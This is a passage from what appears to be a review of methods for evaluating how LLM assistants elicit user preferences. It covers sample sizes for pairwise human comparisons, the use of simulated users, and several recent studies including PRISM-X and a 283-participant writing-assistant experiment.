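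Such a test needs many participants. If each person compares one pair of responses, detecting a true win rate of 60% with 80% probability takes about 195 people at the usual 5% significance level, and detecting one of 55% takes about 780. Zhou and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach in which simulated users compare the systems broadly and people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds. *PRISM-X* (2026) pairs each participant with a simulated twin, which either ranks the person's own conversations or holds new ones. Comparing results from the two tasks could show whether a simulator fails at judging conversations, holding them, or both.

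Several studies meet part of this standard. The GATE study included a baseline with no conversation but not one with a fixed list of questions. M R and colleagues fixed the number of questions in simulation but not in their study with people. Bose and colleagues had one model write every response but scored the responses against known preferences instead of asking the user to choose.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) comes close to testing elicitation with real people. Its 283 participants chose their own writing topics, saw anonymous replies from two assistants side by side at each turn, and continued from the one they preferred. The assistants were an initial model and two versions trained with different simulated users. When explaining their choices, participants described the version trained with a learned simulator as more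 engaging and more aware of context. But the assistants also drafted text, so these preferences do not isolate the effect of their questions.
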